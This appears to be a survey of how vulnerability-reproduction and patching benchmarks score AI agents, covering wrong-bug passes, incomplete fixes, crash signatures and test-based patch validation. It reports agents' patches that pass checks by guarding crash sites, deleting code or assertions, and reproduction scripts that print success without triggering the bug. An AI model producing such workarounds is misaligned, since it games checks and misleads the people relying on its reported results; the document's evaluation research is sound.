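| 0 | Source code of V | An open-ended search for bugs |
| 1 (the main setting) | Also the description | A public report without a PoC |
| 2 | Also the crash report of the recorded PoC | A report with the exact location |
| 3 | Also the fix and the source code of F | An attack on users who haven't installed the update |

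The agent can run its inputs on V as often as it likes, but it never gets results from F. At level 1, it can therefore check whether an input crashes the program but not whether the input will pass. Agents in the original experiments were also told to stop once the program crashed, so they had little reason to check which bug they had triggered.

Wang and colleagues had experts read 150 of the descriptions that passed the filter, and 144 had enough detail to locate the bug. But a detailed description of the wrong bug could also pass that check.

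### A wrong input that passes and a right one that fails

In task arvo-12312, the target bug is a heap buffer overflow in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The overflow is in the code for AAT substitution tables, which tell a program when to replace one character shape with another. GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, wrote a PoC that contains no such table. The PoC instead crashes V in the parser for CFF, a different kind of font data, because that parser uses an index from the file without checking it. A separate commit between V and F added the missing check, so the PoC doesn't crash F and the task counts as solved.

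This error can occur whenever V and F differ by more than the fix, as they did in nearly all the ARVO images that Sijwali and colleagues checked.

The opposite error probably occurred in a task from rawspeed (arvo-3498), a library that reads raw camera photos. Its decoder could use a reference pixel beyond the end of a row. The code handles red and blue pixels in one branch and green pixels in another, and both branches calculated the reference pixel's position the same way. The fix added an end-of-row check only to the red and blue branch. GLM-5.3's input crashed V at the recorded place, but it also crashed F in the same function, so CyberGym rejected it.

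An incomplete fix doesn't always lead to a rejection. In htslib, a library for genetic data, the fix rejects negative positions, but the code then subtracts 1 from the position and uses the result as an index. Position 0 passes the new check, and the code still reads one element before the start of the array. Ding and Wu constructed an input that crashes F in this way. GLM-5.3's input for the same task crashed only V, so it passed.

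In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed F, the patched version. The team manually checked the most suspicious cases and found 18 incomplete fixes. The developers of the map library GDAL, for example, needed three commits to fix one null pointer bug. For all 18, the team replaced F with the first later version that fully fixed the target bug.

Moving F to a later version reduces wrong rejections, but it can increase wrong passes. Suppose a benchmark used pjsip's length check as its target and took F from a week after the fix. By then, the developers had also fixed the overflow in the code for error messages. An input that triggers this second bug would crash V but not F, so it would wrongly pass. If F came directly after the first fix, the same input would crash both versions and correctly fail.

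### An audit of all 1,507 tasks

In November 2026, Ding and Wu published an audit of every CyberGym task. They defined the target as the bug behind the recorded crash and checked whether the description, the fix and the two versions of the program matched it. A language model, deepseek-flash, assessed each task twice, mostly by reading the source code. The two assessments matched on 1,400 tasks. Two human experts examined each of the other 107, and a third decided when they disagreed.

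The audit found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). The table also shows how GLM-5.3's inputs fared in each group.

| Finding | Tasks | Inputs that passed | Passing inputs judged to hit another bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,169 | 1,052 (90.0%) | 39 (3.7%) |
| F still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | 147 (71.7%) | 19 (12.9%) |
| Description and fix both concern another bug | 110 | 70 (63.6%) | 28 (40.0%) |
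| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 9 (64.3%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Only the fix is wrong | 9 | 8 (88.9%) | 0 |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 1,286 (85.3%) | 89 (6.9%) |

Of the 205 tasks in the group, 178 had an incomplete fix. Half of these had an inadequate bounds check, as in htslib, and the rest had a second copy of the faulty code or a parallel branch that the developers hadn't repaired. In the other 27 tasks, the fix was complete, but the description was broad enough to fit a different bug that F still had.

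The group of 110 includes tasks that inherited a wrong fix commit from ARVO. In one QEMU task, the recorded crash is in a simulated network card, but the commit changes how the emulator calculates load addresses for executable files. CyberGym derives each task's description from the commit message, so a wrong commit also results in a description of the wrong bug.

F retains at least part of the target bug in 217 tasks, including 39 in this last group. That is about twelve times as many as the 18 that Wang and colleagues found, largely because the methods differed. Wang and colleagues could find an incomplete fix only if an agent's input happened to crash F, whereas the audit examined the code of every task. But the auditors ran inputs for only some of their examples, so in some of the 217 tasks the remaining bug may be on a path that no input can reach.

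To test the labels, reviewers who couldn't see them rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the two rounds had agreed. They changed two labels from "inconsistent" to "no inconsistency", and the totals above include these corrections. The sample is weaker evidence about problems the audit missed, because the reviewers found no errors in the 40 sampled tasks labelled consistent, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7.5%, or about 85 tasks.

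### How many passing inputs hit the target

Ding and Wu also checked the inputs themselves, using one complete run of GLM-5.3 at level 1. The model had one attempt and four hours per task, without web access. Of its final inputs, 1,286 passed and 149 crashed both versions. In the other 72 tasks, it produced no input that crashed V. The researchers judged the 1,435 crashing inputs in three steps:

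1. If the run on V produced no valid sanitizer report, the evidence was insufficient. This applied to 15 inputs.
2. If an input had passed, and its error type and top three project functions matched the recorded crash, it counted as a hit. This applied to 782.
3. For the remaining 638, deepseek-flash read the crash reports and the source code of both versions, and judged whether the two crashes had the same cause. The researchers decided three of these cases themselves. The result was 425 hits and 213 inputs for other bugs.

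Of the 1,286 passing inputs, 1,187 triggered the intended bug, 89 triggered another bug, and 10 lacked evidence. Counting only passing inputs that triggered the intended bug lowers GLM-5.3's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

Replay was still a useful filter. Of the 213 inputs that the review attributed to other bugs, 124 (58%) also crashed F, so CyberGym had already rejected them. Wrong rejections were rarer than wrong passes. Only 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions had hit the target, and some of those may have crashed F through a different bug.

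The 78.8% score depends on a strict definition of the target bug. A level-1 agent sees the description but not the crash report, so it can lose credit for following its instructions in the 110 tasks whose description concerns a different bug. If all 28 "wrong" inputs in that group triggered the described bug and the benchmark accepted them, the score would be 80.6%.

Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on the inputs. The same language model served as auditor and reviewer, and matching signatures can also give wrong verdicts. The figures come from one run of one model, so they don't show whether the correction would be the same size for other models or change their ranking. But the 39 wrong passes in tasks with no apparent inconsistency suggest that cleaning up the task materials would not be enough.

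### Reproduction scripts that also trigger on patched software

CyberGym at least confirmed that each recorded PoC crashed the vulnerable build and not the patched one. Published reproductions often lack this check. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, August 2026) tested 102 scripts from one research project that had used language models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. In 30 cases, a script produced a sign of success, such as a crash or the message "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED", and Chen also obtained a result on a patched build. The same sign appeared on the patched build in 20 of those cases.

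One of these scripts is supposed to reproduce CVE-2020-1967, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A real attack sends a malformed extension during setup of a TLS 1.3 connection. The script instead calls the function `SSL_check_chain` directly with a null pointer, which can crash any version. A comment in the script reads "simulate vulnerability". The script crashed the vulnerable version, but it also crashed version 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix.

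Even when the sign of the vulnerability disappeared on the patched build, the script hadn't necessarily triggered the intended bug. In five of the ten such cases, the script's behaviour didn't match the CVE entry's description. Two more scripts also reported success on harmless input. Chen tested 19 scripts in total with harmless input, and seven still reported the vulnerability.

There were also false negatives. A script for Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, carried out the attack but reported failure because it looked for a file that the attack never created.

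The two-thirds figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate, since all 102 scripts came from one project. It may also be too high for that project, because some of the systems were so old that their package sources no longer offered the fix. The "patched" builds on those systems may still have been vulnerable, and Chen counts these cases among the 20.

### Why crash signatures split one bug and merge several

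One way to check is to compare the new crash with the recorded one. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) reports that SEC-bench requires the same sanitizer error at the expected location. This rule would probably have rejected the HarfBuzz input, which crashed in a different parser, but it would also reject many correct inputs. Of the 1,187 passing inputs that Ding and Wu judged to be hits, 405 (34%) lacked a complete signature match and needed the review.

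A signature usually consists of the error type and the functions at the top of the call stack. It describes where the program failed, while the identity of a bug depends on the earlier mistake. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, explain the difficulty with a small program:

```
f() or g()  →  format()  →  prepare()  →  output()
               (damages                   (crashes)
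                a string)
```

No single signature length is right for every program. Here, the bug is in `format`, but the crash occurs in `output`. A signature with the top three functions, `output`, `prepare` and `format`, correctly treats all these crashes as one bug. A signature with four functions also includes the caller, `f` or `g`, so the same bug gets two signatures. A signature with only two omits `format`, so if another faulty function also passes damaged strings to `prepare`, crashes from both bugs get the same signature.

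The pjsip bug would split even with short signatures, because it can cause an over-read either in `pj_memcpy` or in the integer decoder.

Developers face the same problem when a fuzzer returns thousands of crashing inputs and they want one report per bug. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes three common approaches to this task, called crash deduplication. Stack hashing compares the top of the call stack, and coverage-based deduplication compares which parts of the code ran. The third approach works backwards from the crash to the instruction that produced the bad value. That instruction is closer to the cause, but finding it requires more analysis.

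Klees and colleagues measured the first two on `cxxfilt`, a tool that makes the internal names in C++ programs readable. They compiled 812 successive versions with ASan and UBSan, ran about 57,000 crashing inputs on each, and recorded which commit stopped each crash. They split one commit that contained five separate fixes, which gave a total of nine bugs.

Stack hashes of the top three functions divided the inputs for these nine bugs into 595 groups, 362 of them for a single bug. About 16% of the hashes also occurred with more than one bug. One rare bug had no hash of its own, so a tool that kept one input per hash could have discarded every input that triggered it. Grouping by coverage was far worse, producing 57,044 supposedly distinct crashes. The experiment used only one program, but splitting one bug into many groups and merging different bugs into one are both likely elsewhere because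 they follow from how signatures work.

Newer tools compare crashes less rigidly. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert stack traces and ASan reports into lists of numbers, then groups crashes whose numbers are close. On more than 300,000 inputs with 50 known causes, it worked better than earlier methods. When several groupings score about equally well, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups, since a bug it overlooks will probably reappear after the next round of fixes. That is sensible for a developer, but a benchmark that merges two bugs may accept a wrong answer, and no later round of fixes will correct it.

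A benchmark can also work without a target bug. FuzzingBrain-Bench has 77 challenges and credits each distinct signature a model produces, up to three per challenge, if three runs of the input give the same result. It has no patched version of the code, so an incomplete fix can't affect the score. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one bug can count several times if inputs reach it by different routes. In one challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 signatures, and the benchmark doesn't establish how many bugs these represent. Such a score measures how well a model finds crashes, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can reproduce a given vulnerability.

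### Other ways to connect an input with a bug

Builders can also remove the unrelated changes between V and F by creating F from V with only the fix added, as Yang and colleagues did for SecPRBench. The HarfBuzz input would then have failed the check, because the fix for the target bug doesn't touch the CFF parser. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues limit unrelated changes but don't always eliminate them. Their vulnerable version is usually the commit directly before the fix, and they exclude a bug if the last vulnerable version is more than ten commits back. Isolating the fix doesn't help when the fix is incomplete, as in rawspeed, or when it repairs two bugs.

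CyberGym-E2E allows another test because its agents also patch the bugs they find. If an agent's patch stops both its own input and the recorded one, the two inputs probably share a cause. Most of the agents' otherwise successful patches don't stop the recorded crash. This is acceptable in CyberGym-E2E because the agents receive no description and may look for any bug. In a reproduction benchmark, the same test could identify inputs that trigger the wrong bug, unless the patch is so broad that it also blocks unrelated inputs.

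Testing a harmless control input takes only one more run. It exposes scripts that report success whatever happens, but it wouldn't have caught the HarfBuzz error, because a normal font doesn't crash V.

Reviewing the root cause can correct both wrong passes and wrong rejections. A reviewer can recognise that two different crashes come from one bug, and the review doesn't depend on F being right. But experts are slow, and a language model's error rate as a reviewer is unknown until someone compares a sample of its verdicts with the experts'. Canaries like Magma's are more dependable because they don't need this judgement, but writing them by hand for 1,507 tasks would be a lot of work.

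Vals AI, a company that tests models on vulnerabilities newer than CyberGym's, accepts a PoC on the basis of two-sided replay only "when the differential oracle is valid". To establish that for a task, and then score an input, a benchmark's builders can proceed in this order:

1. Decide whether the task asks for the bug behind the recorded crash or for any bug that fits the description, and tell the AI system which.
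2. Compare the recorded crash, the description and the fix. Repair or remove the task if they concern different bugs.
3. Build F by adding only the fix to V, and confirm that the recorded PoC crashes V but not F.
4. Search F for other copies and branches of the faulty code. If the bug remains there, complete the fix without importing unrelated changes.
5. Run a harmless input on V and require a clean exit.
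6. Run the submitted input on V and F, several times if the crash is intermittent. Require a sanitizer report on V, and set timeouts and unexplained exits aside as unresolved.
7. Compare the error type and the top functions with the recorded crash. Accept a match provisionally, and send a mismatch to review instead of rejecting it.
8. Review the causes of the mismatches and of inputs that crash both versions. Have a person check a sample of all verdicts, including the matches.
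9. Publish the share of inputs that pass replay and the share that hit the target as separate figures, together with the number of unresolved cases.

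## Judging whether a patch repairs a vulnerability

Once a benchmark's builders know that a PoC triggers the target bug, they can also use that PoC to test patches, because a repaired program should no longer crash on it. But a correct patch has to work on every input, and a benchmark can run only some of them, so builders combine several checks. The table lists these checks roughly from weakest to strongest, with the mistakes each one allows.

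| Check | Bad patches that pass | Good patches that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Any change that compiles, even one that does nothing | Very few, unless the build environment is broken |
| The recorded PoC no longer causes a crash | A guard at the crash site; removal of the whole feature | A repair after which the same input reaches a second bug |
| Variants of the PoC cause no crash | A patch that replaces the crash with a wrong result | A repair as complete as the developers' own, if a variant exploits a gap in their fix |
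| The project's old tests pass | A patch that breaks something no test covers | A repair in a project whose tests sometimes fail at random |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as with a reference fix | A patch that goes wrong only on inputs outside the sample | A repair with different but equally valid output |
| The developer's test passes | A workaround that the test doesn't examine | A repair that handles the bad input in another legitimate way |

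### When the PoC stops crashing the program

The first two checks take little compute, but the absence of a crash counts only if the PoC ran. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a patch no credit for a timeout, a failed build or a missing fuzz target. Otherwise an agent could pass by deleting the file that runs the PoC.

To allow for intermittent crashes, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) runs each PoC ten times and accepts a patch only if the vulnerability never causes a crash. Ten runs will still often miss a crash that occurs only 5% of the time.

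Even reliably blocking a PoC is weak evidence that a patch repairs the vulnerability. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why with CVE-2022-1276, a bug in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions that a virtual machine runs. The compiler and the virtual machine have to follow the same rule for function calls. If a call has up to 14 arguments, each gets its own register, a storage slot in the virtual machine. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register.

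In some assignments, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two of the argument places, so the compiler has to start packing arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. One line of the compiler sets this limit correctly, but a later line compares the number of arguments with 14, so the compiler doesn't pack them when there are exactly 13. The virtual machine then counts 13 + 2 = 15 arguments, expects an array, and treats an ordinary value as its address. ASan reports the bad read in the virtual machine, although the mistake is in the compiler.

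The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine that the value really is an array. This stops the reported crash but leaves two problems:

- Other routines in the virtual machine also read arguments, and they have no such check. A similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds.
- If the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program silently computes a wrong answer.

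Variant inputs can reveal the first problem. The second causes no crash, so finding it requires a comparison with correct output.

Agents often patch the crash site in this way. OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the recorded crash in 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix is outside the functions in the crash report's call chain, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed a function in that chain.

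### Variants of the recorded attack

Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how often a patch blocks the attack that the patching agent has seen but not other attacks. In their system, one agent writes an attack on a known vulnerability, a second patches the program, and the first then attacks the patched version. They tested it on 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found another working attack after the patch had blocked the first one. With three other models, the share ranged from 31% to 47%.

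These shares are upper limits on how often a substantially different attack exists, because the system rejected exact repeats of old attacks but didn't check for reworded ones.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also wrote 324 attacks by hand that work on the vulnerable versions and fail after the developers' fix. They used these attacks to test patches from LoopRepair, an existing repair system. LoopRepair's own check, which replays one crashing input, had accepted patches for 30 of 40 bugs. The patches blocked every handwritten attack for only 10 of the 39 bugs that the team could score.

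For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the team also found attacks that still work after the developers' fix. One is in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the directory chosen by the user. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path starts with the path of that directory:

```
directory:       /tmp/x/target
malicious file:  /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
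```

The second path starts with the characters of the first, so the check allows it. In 2025 the developers changed the check to require a separator after `target`.

A benchmark that requires patches to stop such an attack will fail a patch identical to the developers' 2016 fix, but a benchmark that doesn't require this will pass a patch with a known hole. Iranmanesh and colleagues report separate scores for the two kinds of attack. This seems the best solution, because the second score depends partly on their own judgement of what belongs to the vulnerability. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps, some more than nine years after the first fix, which suggests that at least those gaps mattered.

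### PatchBench: variants, tests and output together

PatchBench combines most of these checks. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and all the original bugs come from ARVO. Shen and colleagues chose bugs for which a guard at the crash site is unlikely to be enough. The developers' fix had to be outside the functions in the crash report's call chain. The team also compared two sets of functions: *F*p, the call chain when the program first reaches the code that the developers repaired, and *F*c, the call chain at the crash. They kept a bug only if at most half of all the functions in the two chains appear in both:

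```
|Fp ∩ Fc| / |Fp ∪ Fc| ≤ 1/2
```

They then moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They also wrote a reference fix for each task by hand, starting from the developers' patch. They dropped the task if that patch didn't address the root cause, and removed any unrelated changes it contained.

To create test inputs, the team fuzzed each vulnerable program in two ways for ten minutes each. The first fuzzer started from the PoC and stayed close to its path through the program, and the second explored more widely. The first found a median of 33 new crashing variants per bug, and the second found four. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes four checks:

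1. No input that crashes the vulnerable program, but not the reference version, causes a sanitizer report.
2. No harmless input, meaning one that causes no report on either version, causes a report on the patched program.
3. Harmless inputs give the same output as on the reference version. Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a parsed object or a file.
4. The patched program passes every project test that the reference version passes.

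Before the third check, the team runs the reference version three times and discards any input whose output varies.

The table shows the results for 11 agents. The "Variants" column shows the results of the first check, and "Behaviour" combines the other three. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models.

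| Agent | Recorded PoC | Variants | Behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
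| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the agents stopped the recorded PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so checking the PoC alone inflates the score by a factor of 1.83. Because this factor ranges from 1.57 for RoboDuck to 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, checking the PoC alone also changes the ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth by PoCs stopped but eighth by tasks solved.

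Codex stopped the recorded crash in 207 tasks and solved 126 of them. Of the other 81 patches, 33 failed on a variant, and 48 blocked every variant but failed a check of the program's behaviour. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the rewrite also changed the number of faces in the model. Buttercup stopped a crash in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracts data about encrypted connections.

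Comparing outputs produces few obvious false alarms. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this check, and Shen and colleagues found by hand that none of them had fixed the vulnerability. They give no similar count for patches that failed the other checks. A manual review also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches the checks accepted leave part of the root cause in place. Rejecting these patches would lower the agent's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

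PatchBench's selection of tasks makes the inflation larger than it would be on an ordinary set of bugs, because it excludes every bug whose fix is in the crash's call chain. These are the bugs for which a patch near the crash is most likely to be right, and they make up 208 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench. Suppose Codex solved 59.2% of the other 92, the same rate as on PatchBench, and every patch that stopped the crash in the 208 was correct. It would solve about 86% of SEC-bench, and the PoC check would inflate its score by a factor of 1.14 instead of 1.64. The real factor is probably between the two, because some patches for the easier tasks will also be wrong.

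### What a developer's test adds

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test that records how the program should now handle the input. One example is a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. The old code gave each argument a numeric type code, such as 5 for a floating-point number or 6 for a string. If the two codes totaled at least 12, it treated both arguments as strings. But 5 and 7 also add up to 12, so the code could read a floating-point number as a string and crash.

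The developers' patch checks each type separately and sends mixed arguments to the code for numbers. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an AI repair system's patch, which raises an error just before the string access unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. But PHP allows mixed arguments, and the developers' test checks that `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The AI system's patch rejects this valid call.

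PatchBench's comparison of outputs would probably miss this mistake. The call crashed the old program, so it would not be among the harmless inputs. The check on crashing inputs accepts any result without a sanitizer report, including an error message. The project's tests would catch the mistake only if they already included the developer's new test.

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, from 209 bugs in 20 C and C++ projects, each with a test that the developers had added. They ran three repair systems, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times per bug. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the proof of concept from triggering the bug and passed the old tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' added test.

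Le, Shi and Xing made a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and two newer models, on 112 bugs from 84 projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Their oracle builds the patched program, runs the PoC, runs the project's old tests, and then adds the developer's test and runs the tests again. A bug counts as resolved only if the patch passes all four phases. The last column of the table shows how many of the patches that stopped the PoC failed the developer's test.

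| Model | PoC | Old tests | Developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The old tests accept nearly every patch, so they barely distinguish the models. The gap between the PoC and the developer's test was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the PoC for 23 of the 25 bugs but passed the developer's test for only nine. Each model had one run per bug, so small differences between models mean little.

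The developer's test is close to a stricter version of the PoC check. Le and colleagues recorded 734 results across all their experiments, and only one was a patch that passed the developer's test while the PoC still worked.

### Whether the test rejects valid alternatives

The main objection to developers' tests is that a bug can have several good repairs, but a test checks for the result of only one. PVBench's tests are often very specific. One for the Python interpreter requires a `TypeError`, so a patch that rejected the same bad input with a `ValueError` would fail. Another, for the XML library libxml2, checks the text of an error message.

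Some evidence supports the objection. *CVE-Bench*, a set of 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, has one security test per task that fails before the fix and passes after it. The results appear in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026). A May 2026 correction to that article reported that five of the tests had rejected valid repairs. Fixing those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points but didn't change the ranking.

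Yu and colleagues also sorted the 1,250 rejected patches by cause:

- 680 changed the right function but violated a specification or a documented requirement, as in `range()`.
- 515 changed a different function from the developers' patch. The team counts these as having the wrong root cause.
- 55 used poor coding practice, such as an overflow check that the compiler may delete.

Only the second group is doubtful, because a valid repair can be in a different function. The team also reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' test. They judged 74% equivalent to the developers' patch and another 16% correct but slower or less clear. The other 172 patches (10%) bypassed a safety check, for example by deleting an assertion or allocating far more memory than the program needs.

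These counts give a range for the share of correct patches among the 2,952 that passed the PoC and the old tests. If every rejection was right, 1,702 − 172 = 1,530 patches were correct, or 52%. If all 570 rejected patches in the second and third groups were valid, 2,100 were correct, or 71%. The developer's test accepted 58%, so it could be too strict if it rejected enough valid alternatives. Even at the upper end of this range, 29% of the patches were wrong.

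Le and colleagues recommend treating the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality. The 172 workarounds show that the pass rate can also overstate quality, so it is safer to call it an estimate.

A good patch can also fail because the agent's test edits conflict with the developers'. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the bug and then improved an existing test. The developers had changed the same test, so the evaluation couldn't add their version to the agent's code and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files to their original state before they add the developers' test.

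Expert review can settle doubtful cases. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls it usually reliable but too laborious for the number of vulnerabilities that now need patches. Reviewers can save effort by checking only the patches that stop every known attack, pass the old tests and fail the developer's test, since valid alternatives will be in that group. But they also need to check a sample of accepted patches to find workarounds.

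### AutoPatchBench, the AI Cyber Challenge and CRSBench

Three other evaluations use different combinations of these checks. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) has 136 bugs from ARVO. It fuzzes each patched program for ten minutes and then compares it with the developers' version while both run. A debugger reads the arguments, local variables and return values after the patched function returns, and any difference counts as a failure.

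With the models of early 2025 and a simple patching program, about 60% of tasks ended in a patch that built and stopped the PoC. Only 5% to 11% also passed fuzzing and the comparison. Meta asked security experts to review 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed fuzzing:

| | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accepted the patch | 5 | 0 |
| Experts rejected the patch | 7 | 32 |

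More than half of the patches that passed the comparison were wrong. The comparison rejected no good patches, but the sample contained only five, so the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as about 50%. Shen and colleagues expect some wrong rejections because two programs can compute different internal values and still produce the same output. PatchBench compares only the final output for this reason.

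In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, systems had to find vulnerabilities, confirm each one with a working PoC and produce a patch that stops it, according to Chin, Kim and colleagues in *OSS-CRS*. Security experts wrote the 63 vulnerabilities in the final round for the competition, 40 in C and 23 in Java. According to Shen and colleagues, the scoring included the projects' tests but no comparison of outputs. The organisers kept the final security tests hidden, so outsiders can't tell how many variants those tests contained. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of patches by the winning team, Team Atlanta, and by Claude Code, which found that between 16% and 38% of the patches that had passed all automatic checks were still wrong.

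The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench* continues this approach with 315 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. A patch has to stop the recorded PoC and several prepared variants, and then pass the project's functionality tests.

| Evaluation | Variants | Project's old tests | Comparison with the reference fix | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench | Fuzzing | No | Values inside the program | No |
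| AI Cyber Challenge | Hidden | Yes | No | Not stated |
| CRSBench | Prepared in advance | Yes | No | Not stated |
| PatchBench | Fuzzing in two stages | Yes | Final output | Only if the project's tests include it |
| PVBench | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Le and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

According to OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in 86% to 87% of trials. Codex scored 87.3% on CRSBench but only 59.2% on PatchBench, where it used a newer model.

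Several differences between the benchmarks could contribute to this gap. In about two thirds of CRSBench's trials, the agent receives the commit that introduced the bug, which narrows the search. Without it, Codex's score falls slightly, to 85.7%. CRSBench also allows $30 per trial and PatchBench only $5, but raising PatchBench's limit to $25 increased Codex's score by only 2.3 points. If PatchBench did not compare outputs, the score would be 8.5 points higher.

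The location of the fix probably matters too. In CRSBench, success falls from 90% when the developers' fix is in the function that crashed to 81% when it is in a different file. Even the different-file tasks are probably easier than PatchBench's, because the fix can still be in the crash's call chain, where an agent that follows the crash report will find it.

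## Using tests to judge ordinary code and the security of generated code

Most bugs in ordinary software produce a wrong result without crashing, so a sanitizer can't show whether a patch fixes them. Benchmark builders score patches for these bugs mainly with the developers' tests. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, made this the standard method. In each task, an AI system receives the old code and an issue (a written bug report or request) and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests to check whether the patch resolves the issue.

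### From a fix commit to a verdict

The builders separate the tests in a fix commit from the rest of the change. They run the project's tests, including the new ones, on the old code and then on the fixed code, and sort the tests by result.

| Old code | Fixed code | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass: checks whether a patch resolves the issue |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass: checks whether a patch breaks something else |
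| Fails | Fails | None, because even the developers' fix fails it |
| Passes | Fails | None, because the fix changed the tested behaviour or the test is unstable |

A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

Running the tests on the old code is necessary because many tests that come with a fix don't test the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents wrote to speed up programs and that developers accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code.

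A task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how the method works and how it can fail. The function `PolyFit` fits a curve through pairs of values, x and y, and the issue asks it to cope with missing values. The developer's test uses data in which both x and y have gaps. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a patch by an IBM agent that passes this test. It removes the missing values from x and from y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. Suppose the full data are x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 2, 4, 6, 8:

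| Missing values | Remaining x | Remaining y | Result of the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third x and third y | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | Correct curve |
| Third x only | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Error, because the lengths differ |
| First x and third y | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 8 | Wrong curve, because the values no longer match up |

A correct repair removes a whole pair if either value is missing. The developer's test covers only cases like the one in the first row, so the benchmark recorded the patch as a success.

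### Weak tests that accept wrong code

This problem is older than SWE-bench. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by a factor of 80 and showed that the original tests were insufficient.

UTBoost applied the same idea to SWE-bench. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and the team ran them on both the reference fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were at fault. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests in two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. For the 26 of these tasks in Verified, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong.

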